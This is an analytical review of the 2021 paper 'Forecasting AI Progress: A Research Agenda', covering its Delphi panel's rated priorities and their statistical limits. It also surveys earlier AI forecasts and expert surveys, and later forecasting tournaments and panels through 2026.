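# "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" (2021) and what later forecasting work did with its priorities

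## AI forecasting before 2021 and the methods the paper reviewed

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate how artificial intelligence will develop, including when machines will gain particular abilities, how fast the resources behind them will grow, and which jobs they will be able to do. AI researchers have made such predictions since the 1950s, but few people studied how to make them well. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Ross Gruetzemacher (Auburn University), Florian Dorner (Freie Universität Berlin), Niko Bernaola-Alvarez (Universidad Politécnica de Madrid), Charlie Giattino (Oxford) and David Manheim (Haifa) asked a small panel of experts which questions and methods research on AI forecasting should prioritize. They released a preprint in August 2020, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the final version in 2021.

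"Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" described AI forecasting as a field that lacked direction. Governments and researchers in AI safety and governance had to plan around AI progress, but little work existed on forecasting it. Nobody had published a balanced overview, and the people in this varied field had not agreed on where it should go. Even the journal that published the paper, the leading one for technology forecasting, had carried few studies of AI as a whole.

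AI is also hard to forecast because it covers fields as varied as self-driving cars, synthetic media and personalized medicine, and several of its branches could each change the economy. Psychologists have trouble defining and measuring intelligence in people, and their tests do not carry over to machines. The authors still saw grounds for hope. Some trends in computing had run smoothly for decades, and people had learned to forecast world politics with some accuracy, even though political events offer few smooth trends to extrapolate.

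### Targets, indicators and kinds of method

A forecasting target is the event or quantity that someone predicts. A good target leaves little room for argument about the outcome, such as whether a computer will beat the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1997. Once the outcome is known, the forecast counts as resolved, and anyone can score it. Validation means checking how well forecasts, or the methods behind them, match outcomes. It is slow for distant targets, because a forecaster who names 2060 may wait decades before the forecast can be checked.

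An indicator is a measured quantity that tracks progress, such as the computing power used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks researchers use to score and compare AI systems, and benchmark scores are a common indicator.

Statistical methods forecast from data by extending a trend or fitting a model. Judgmental methods use people's estimates, and the most common are interviews and surveys. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. In forecasting tournaments, people compete on the same list of questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran tournaments on world politics, called participants with unusually accurate records superforecasters. He and Dan Gardner put the limit of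 useful geopolitical forecasting at roughly five years, while most AI surveys ask about developments decades away.

Hybrid methods combine data-based models with human judgment, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found little existing work on them. Scenario analysis, which describes possible futures without necessarily predicting that any one of them will happen, falls outside this division of methods.

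The paper reviews earlier work only briefly. The authors say a full literature review was beyond their scope and recommend one as future work. They give most cases a sentence or less, so readers need the original studies to judge how good the forecasts were.

### Extending a trend

The paper's main example is a chess forecast. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line. Elo ratings estimate a player's strength from results against other rated players. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the line showed a program overtaking Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, and IBM's Deep Blue did beat him that year.

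The extrapolation was right to the year about Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov, but nine years early about when the top machine rating would pass the top human one. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by AI Impacts, a nonprofit that collects evidence on AI timelines, explains that winning the match did not mean Deep Blue had the higher rating. It uses the records of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, in which the top machine rating passed the top human one only in 2006, with the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902 and Kasparov at 2851. Even a nine-year error is much smaller than the three-decade error in an earlier forecast based on judgment. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, recounts that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

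Chess had a single agreed scale and thirty years of data, but AI in general has no such scale, so forecasters look for indirect measures. In a 2018 analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used the computing power that researchers needed to train groundbreaking models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place this analysis among the most significant forecasts other than the surveys. Other researchers extended trends in spending on large AI projects, or in the computation needed to reproduce an earlier result.

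A smooth trend may still be of little use for predicting what people care about. A language model's prediction error falls steadily as computing power grows, but in 2020 researchers did not understand well which tasks a model with a given error could do, and progress on individual tasks often came in jumps.

Some earlier forecasters relied on an assumption to bridge that gap. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, object that this sort of argument works only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights. Hardware trends can't be used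 to predict when any necessary insights will come.

Forecasts of automation form a related literature. In its best-known result, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored hundreds of occupations and projected that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. The estimate covers jobs that machines could do, whether or not employers use them, so it is not a forecast that 47% of jobs will disappear. Because it also gives no date more specific than "coming decades", no employment figure for a particular year could prove it right or wrong.

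### Asking the experts

Surveys make up a large part of the literature. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major surveys of experts and non-experts since 2006, five of them academic studies involving experts. They trace the practice back to a poll at the 1950s Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. However, Muehlhauser, who went through several histories of AI, knew of no survey before 1972.

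That survey was published in 1973, in an article by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists took part. The question on timing offered five options, from five years to more than 50. Of those who answered it, about 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% chose 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the article has very little on method, and it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

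The median choice was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* finds that this was not much more optimistic, in years remaining, than what experts said four decades later. The answers fit poorly with the usual story that early computer scientists all expected thinking machines within a generation.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put similar questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", partly to avoid phrases that respondents would associate with a particular camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. The median years across all respondents were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

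| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The headline year depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who wanted the field to return to building general AI, gave 42% of the answers, and their median is the same as the overall median. The medians for the other three groups were eight to ten years later. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because some respondents named very distant years. It would have been even later if answers of "never" could have been included in the average.

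Some skeptics did not take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents and got three replies, too few to show whether non-response had skewed the results. They say they wanted to gauge perceptions rather than obtain well-founded predictions.

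For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a more clearly defined group. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 of 1,634 researchers replied. Their definition of HLMI was more demanding, requiring unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

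The average combines groups with very different forecasts. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Some people named the year by which HLMI was, say, 50% likely, and others gave its probability by a fixed year. Logically, both forms ask about the same belief, but people who named years expected HLMI sooner.

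Another subset of respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. But respondents gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI.

That 77-year gap looks much more like evidence that the respondents had no settled forecast, and that the wording partly determined their answers, than like information about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that its compilers kept updating, supports this reading. In seven other surveys, the median dates for a 50% chance all fell between 2035 and 2050. In the 2016 survey alone, they ranged from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on the framing.

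### The record by 2020

Gruetzemacher and colleagues judged that most earlier attempts to forecast AI had "not been very effective", with the chess forecast as an exception. The best-known evidence for this kind of judgment comes from Armstrong and Sotala. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. These years varied widely, often by fifty years, yet suspiciously many of the predictions (34 of the 95) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after they were made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern.

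Armstrong and Sotala expected predictions of AI's arrival to be poor, because experts do well when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and people who predict when AI will arrive get almost none. Their paper's most striking claim was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) claim that expertise made no difference to AI predictions rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public dataset had no column dividing experts from non-experts. They had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction relied on unexplained expert opinion. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and prolific predictors such as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they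 made the error. The data are sparse, but the groups did differ when Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's background. Of the predictions from researchers on artificial general intelligence, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AI and futurism.

The scatter and the bunching remain after the correction, but the sample limits what anyone can conclude from them. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or the subjects of a single interview series in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts is less critical than Armstrong and Sotala, concluding in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

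Much of the difficulty comes from how the target is defined. A machine that did nearly all office work as well as people do, but cost more and could not fix a sink, might meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI but would certainly fail Grace and colleagues'. Even the looser definition leaves open what "most human professions" covers, and Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have said whether they meant most professions or the ones most people work in. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving complains that HLMI forecasts rarely define the predicted capability precisely. As an example of a more precise target, it describes machines that can replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations, after 12 months of training, at human cost.

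Progress toward HLMI is also hard to check along the way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that no metric exists for it, whereas the chess forecasters could look up the current rating at any time. Grace and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking about 32 narrower milestones in their survey. The median respondent expected machines to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 3.6 years, fold laundry as well as a shop employee in 5.6, and match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in 33.8. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within a decade, and the team hoped the outcomes would show which experts to trust. Nearly all of those dates were still in the future in August 2020. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still list a shortage of resolved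 forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

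## The Delphi study and its research priorities

Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their agenda on a small Delphi study. They looked for people with experience in economics, technology forecasting, AI forecasting or foresight work on AI, and found only 32 to invite. Fifteen took part: five from universities, four from companies, four from nonprofits and two from governments.

### From open questions to ratings

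In the first round, the panelists answered four open questions: whether forecasting AI progress was, or could become, a well-defined research topic, which questions and methods researchers should prioritize, and which important topics the field neglected. Most agreed that the field was or could be well defined. They most often proposed questions about how to measure what goes into AI development and how to judge what comes out of it. About 60% of the views on methods favored statistical modeling, 25% judgmental techniques and 15% hybrids.

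Four organizers then merged repeated answers, grouped similar ones and paraphrased most of them, which left 39 questions and 29 methods. They put these lists in a shared online document where the panelists could comment anonymously and discuss any disagreements. The organizers made this step optional to keep people from dropping out, and they received two minor comments.

In the last step, the panelists rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, and could skip any item. Twelve of the fifteen sent in ratings.

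In a classic Delphi, the twelve panelists would then have seen the group's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. Here they saw one another's ideas between rounds, but nobody rescored an item after seeing the others' scores. The results are therefore closer to a single poll of twelve people than to a consensus. Another round might have shown whether panelists who disagreed had different evidence or had read an item differently.

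The organizers showed panelists the groups of questions roughly in order of how many first-round answers touched on each, which may also have influenced the ratings. The order can't have decided the outcome, though, because the highest-scoring question was in the eighth group.

### What the scores can bear

These are some of the average scores from the August 2020 preprint:

| Item | Importance | Feasibility |
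|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | |
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| How language processing affects AI capabilities | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| How to develop a discipline like psychometrics for AI | 3.00 | 3.09 |
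| **Methods** | | |
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

In the journal version's abstract, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still name validation and making forecasts useful for action among the highest priorities, along with the quality of performance metrics.

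No question averaged below 3 for importance, probably because the panelists were rating ideas that at least one of them had proposed as priorities. The authors therefore warn against reading a low score as a sign that a question is unimportant.

Small differences between scores mean little with so few raters. The standard error of an average, which is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters, roughly measures how much the average would vary between similar groups of raters. Eight people rated the importance of validation, with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the standard error is 0.74/√8, or about 0.26. The next two questions scored only 0.08 and 0.14 lower, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

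"Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" concludes that validation should be the highest priority because it scored well on both scales, but the question about targets for near-term decisions scored nearly the same on both. The paper also describes validation as the most feasible question, although seven others have higher feasibility scores in its table.

A comparison between hybrid methods and forecasting tournaments is much more reliable. Hybrid methods scored 1.53 higher on importance, nearly three times the combined standard error of about 0.54 (from about 0.34 for hybrid methods and 0.42 for tournaments). They scored only 0.23 higher than identifying clear targets. "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" calls the score for hybrid methods "significantly higher" than that of any other method, but the numbers do not support this.

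An average rating also doesn't show how much panelists disagreed. The ratings for prediction markets had a standard deviation of 1.59, which is very large on a five-point scale, so some panelists probably thought highly of these markets while others saw almost no use for them.

The question about language processing scored well below the overall average of 3.82. The authors noticed this because language models were improving quickly at the time, and they thought it was because panelists tended to rate general questions above specific ones. The panel had finished at least the first round before OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, since the authors looked up the respondents' citation counts that February. In hindsight, the low score looks like the panel's clearest mistake, because AI went on to gain new abilities mainly through language models.

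The low score for a discipline like psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, is harder to interpret. Panelists gave 4.20 to combining benchmark results into metrics for comparison with humans, which the authors regard as much the same idea. Item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, scored 3.00, but only two people rated it. The authors suspected that many panelists did not understand the term, which they had used to shorten a longer first-round answer. These scores therefore don't show that the panel considered psychometric methods and rejected them.

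### From scores to proposals

The panel supplied the questions and methods and scored them. The authors used their own expertise to design most of the concrete projects, because the scores did not translate directly into studies.

One group of projects would compare forecasting methods. The panel had rated the question of how well existing methods, such as prediction markets and the Delphi technique, forecast technology at 4.14 for importance and 4.02 for feasibility. The authors proposed running a Delphi with PhD students in AI on the same targets that forecasters were already predicting on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Other students could give their forecasts in surveys and structured interviews around the time Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on those targets.

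Using the same targets matters because a method can look accurate if it was only used on easy questions. "Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" proposes using students because there are few AI experts, and badly run studies might tire them out and make them refuse later requests. A method that works with students may perform differently with senior researchers, so the experiment would only be a first test.

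Checking long-term forecasts is much slower. The panel gave the question of how effective long-term forecasting is a 4.10 for importance, but the lowest feasibility score of any question. The authors recommended studies that check accuracy after five to ten years, preferably with superforecasters. Researchers could then ask participants with good records to make later forecasts, and see whether people who forecast well over short periods also do well over long ones.

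"Forecasting AI Progress" also suggests two ways to learn something sooner. One is to collect old forecasts, as a 2012 project at the Tauri Group in Virginia set out to do with about 1,000 technology forecasts. That project did not separate AI from computing, so the paper suggests obtaining its data and sorting them again. The other is to model how the accuracy of a method or an expert changes with the number of years ahead, and apply the model to forecasts that have not yet resolved. This second approach assumes that accuracy keeps changing in the same way over time spans nobody has tested, which is much of what a long-term study would need to find out.

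Breaking abstract targets into parts scored 4.11 for importance and 3.64 for feasibility. The paper's example is a forecast of performance on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, on January 1, 2021. A forecasting model would predict the score from the number of parameters in the largest trained model and the size in gigabytes of the largest cleaned dataset. If the forecast turned out wrong, researchers could check whether they had misjudged the inputs or the relationship between the inputs and the score, which they could not do with a single guess about the benchmark.

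"Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda" started from criteria for choosing targets that the governance researcher Allan Dafoe set out in 2018. A target should have a clear outcome, be likely to occur in the near term, and indicate progress that matters to decision makers. It also proposed asking policy professionals and executives which past targets would have helped them. This would directly address the panel's interest in near-term decisions, because a target can be easy to score and still be useless to the people making plans.

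The panel also wanted better indicators. It rated the question of which indicators are most useful 4.10 for importance, and the question of how to aggregate and report metrics 4.09. The second question had the highest feasibility score of all, at 4.31. The authors proposed a public repository for data on every suggested indicator, including social indicators, benchmark scores, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. This would make extrapolation easier, but forecasters would still have to work out which trends mattered, and the authors considered that the harder part.

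Their proposals on informing decision makers were less specific. They suggested comparing the effects of different ways of presenting forecasts, and learning from how climate scientists and disaster forecasters communicate probabilities. The panel had also rated the question of information hazards 4.17, but the preprint proposes no study of these hazards, which are harms that could come from publishing accurate information.

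"Forecasting AI Progress" departs most clearly from its panel on literature reviews. Panelists placed these joint eighth among the 29 methods for importance, with a score of 3.88, but the paper gives them the highest priority because newcomers could do them with few resources and little prior knowledge, and would learn the field along the way. The paper also calls literature reviews the most feasible method, but in its own table they scored 4.43 for feasibility, below the 4.60 for expert adjustment, in which experts correct a model's forecast.

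The panel scored hybrid methods highest, but the proposals for them were among the least developed. "Forecasting AI Progress" pointed readers to Gruetzemacher's 2019 framework and to an unfunded 2017 proposal by Tetlock for a new kind of tournament, and acknowledged that neither had been demonstrated in practice. Expert adjustment, which the organizers had listed with the judgmental methods, would have made a simple first test, since it already combines a model with human judgment and the panel considered it very feasible.

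The authors were also reluctant to accept the panel's low opinion of judgmental methods. Of the nine methods that scored highest for importance, five were statistical and only one was judgmental. That one was identifying clear targets, which any kind of forecast needs. The authors responded that Tetlock, after years of criticizing expert judgment, had come to see value in it for AI forecasting. They took this as a reason to doubt the scores, though they conceded that he was only one expert. His opinion is a reason to test judgmental methods, but it isn't evidence of their accuracy.

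The authors added some topics themselves. They thought the panel might have overlooked the need for shared definitions and for councils that could rule on disputes over whether a target had occurred.

### Weaknesses and the authors' replies

The missing ratings are a serious problem. Between seven and eleven people rated the importance of each question, and between two and nine rated each method. The standard errors above account for these small numbers, but not for why people skipped items. Panelists may have been more likely to rate methods they knew and liked.

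Only six of the twelve rated the importance of hybrid methods. If the other six had each given a 3, the average would have fallen from 4.52 to 3.76, just above the 3.64 average for all methods. Nobody knows how those six would have answered, but the example shows how much the top score depends on who chose to rate hybrid methods.

"Forecasting AI Progress" reports that more participants left gaps in their answers than expected, and that attempts to correct for this were insufficient. It argues that keeping 80% of the first-round participants justified accepting these gaps. It also limits the number of firm recommendations it makes. This defense of the design is reasonable, since demanding complete answers from busy experts might have left almost nobody to analyze, but it does not make the ranking of methods more reliable.

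Self-selection affected who was on the panel. Only ten of the 27 experts who had published on the topic took part, while all five who had not published did. The 17 who did not respond also had more citations, with a median of 2,088 against 1,195 for the published respondents. The five unpublished panelists had all helped develop forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets, and were involved in efforts to forecast AI.

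In their announcement on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk and the practice of forecasting, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the panel as 15 leading researchers, most of them members of the forum's community. A panel of economists and technology forecasters with no connection to LessWrong might well have had other priorities.

The authors acknowledge that self-selection probably affected the results and that practitioners seem overrepresented. They reply that the study was exploratory, that the panel still represented a significant part of a very small field, and that six of the non-respondents were not known to be working on AI forecasting at the time. They also judged from the non-respondents' published work that a different sample would have produced similar broad trends. This last reply is weak, because a person's publications are a poor guide to how they would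 rate 67 items.

Prediction markets and tournaments both scored below average, so a bias toward these methods among the panel's five platform developers does not explain the results. However, some of the five may have dropped out before the ratings.

The organizers also accidentally left the first question on the list off the rating sheet, so only 38 of the 39 questions have scores. The omitted question asked what the most important forecasting targets are. It would probably have scored well, because the three more specific questions under it scored 4.00, 4.11 and 4.48 for importance and the panelists tended to favor general questions. The authors disclose the error and do not estimate the missing score.

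### Reception and later use

The authors announced the preprint on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum on 10 August 2020 and said they would wait about a month for comments before submitting it to the journal. The discussion was short, and nobody challenged the scores or the choice of panel. One reader, who had not heard of the Delphi method before, was glad to see concrete questions but thought that making progress on them might be harder than listing them. The reader also found the tables a little blurry. One of the authors agreed that progress would be hard and said that they were already working on a few parts of the agenda in a different project.

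Some readers used the agenda as a source of research ideas. Effective Altruism Forum posts that link to it include a directory of open research questions, a 2021 discussion of important questions in the behavioral sciences, and a 2022 overview for a summer research fellowship.

*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), whose authors include Charlie Giattino, also cites the agenda. So does *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon* (2025), which models AI development as a series of S-shaped growth curves. The panel had rated learning from long-range techniques of this kind 3.71 for importance and 4.29 for feasibility. The citations do not show that the agenda prompted either study. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to actual decisions and independently validating influential models, which were two of the panel's main concerns,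 but they do not cite the agenda in the first four chapters of their review, which include the one on forecasting methods.

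## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments since 2021

Few forecasts of AI progress had resolved when the agenda appeared. The first large set to resolve came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some on events a few years ahead and others on risks up to 2100. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, partly to learn whether people with opposing views could change one another's minds.

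### Results of the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
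| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be, because all four results depended on better language models. Anyone who misjudged language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

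Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but not on the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

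Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. They did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

The mix of questions favored both rules. Many questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened. A rule that always predicts no change gets a perfect score on such a question, while a careful forecaster who allows a 5% chance scores slightly worse. Others were about slow-moving quantities, so their trends continued. A no-change forecast would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, but these were only a small part of the 38 questions. The agenda's panel had rated extrapolation well above tournaments, and this result gives that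 ranking little support for AI.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

A later survey gave a better impression of human forecasters. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyze the results:

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
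|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
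| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks in the table, because late respondents had to predict a much smaller rise. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the organizers updated the figures some weeks after the survey opened.

On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and based their forecasts on how hard the tasks were. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because their models' skill at hacking would bring them more scrutiny.

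Respondents saw an outdated revenue figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

The AI Digest's respondents had an easier task than the tournament's participants. They forecast one year ahead instead of up to three, and they had seen two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, just after the tournament ended. The two sets of results also measure different things. A median close to the outcome doesn't show how much probability each person gave to that outcome.

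The respondents were also unusual. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Progress was fast, but expecting fast progress does not seem to explain why the respondents did well. Those who gave dates for HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, though the difference was not statistically significant.

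The type of question probably also mattered. Benchmarks have published scores that anyone can extrapolate, but there is much less data on AI's effects. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models' potential to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. The agenda's panel had wanted targets that matter for practical decisions, and this evidence suggests that such targets are harder to forecast than test scores.

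### Near-term accuracy and long-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. This bears on the agenda's question about long-term forecasting because one shortcut would be to trust the long-term views of people with good short-term records.

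People who expected catastrophe had thus forecast the near term about as well as people who did not, so the two sides' records in the tournament do not yet help settle the argument over AI risk.

The result leaves open whether short-term skill helps with long-term questions. Researchers would have to compare short-term accuracy with long-term accuracy to find out, and nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are accurate. Even if the most accurate short-term forecasters were better judges of the distant future, they could still disagree with each other about it and produce the same zero correlation. Researchers could also have missed a weak correlation, because 38 questions are a rough measure of skill and the participants' scores were close together.

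The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, which fits the agenda's proposal to check forecasts after five to ten years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

There is more evidence about shorter periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, so events forecast at 30% happened about 30% of the time. However, forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, so good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration on the most important questions.

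### Surveys of the distant future

Researchers still asked about distant dates. Grace and colleagues repeated their 2016 survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 AI researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. A thirteen-year shift between surveys one year apart suggests that respondents' views were far from settled, although new language models had given them good reason to change their minds.

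The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labor also persisted in this much larger sample. Respondents in 2023 gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, almost seventy years later than their date for HLMI.

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, who are surveyed along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many questions are about the next few years, and for quantities respondents usually give a range as well as a central estimate. Repeating the survey lets the institute see when respondents change their minds and, eventually, whether the most accurate ones hold different views about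 the long term.

Experts disagreed widely in the first three surveys. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and half from each person's own uncertainty. Forecasts differed little between kinds of expert, such as economists and computer scientists. Most of the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

In November 2025, the institute corrected its wording of one early result after a reader objected. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would happen. These are different claims, because someone who is certain that 23% of panelists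 will choose "rapid" is also certain that most of them will not. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, discusses the mistake.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panelists considered a commercial AI system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047.

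The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including that possibility lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 to about 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, since the medians may come from different people, but it still puts the panel's date roughly a decade after the one from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even though HLMI is the harder target and includes physical work.

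The panel also came to expect a larger impact from AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

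The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, closed in June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. At most one of these conditions can come true, so researchers will never be able to score both forecasts.

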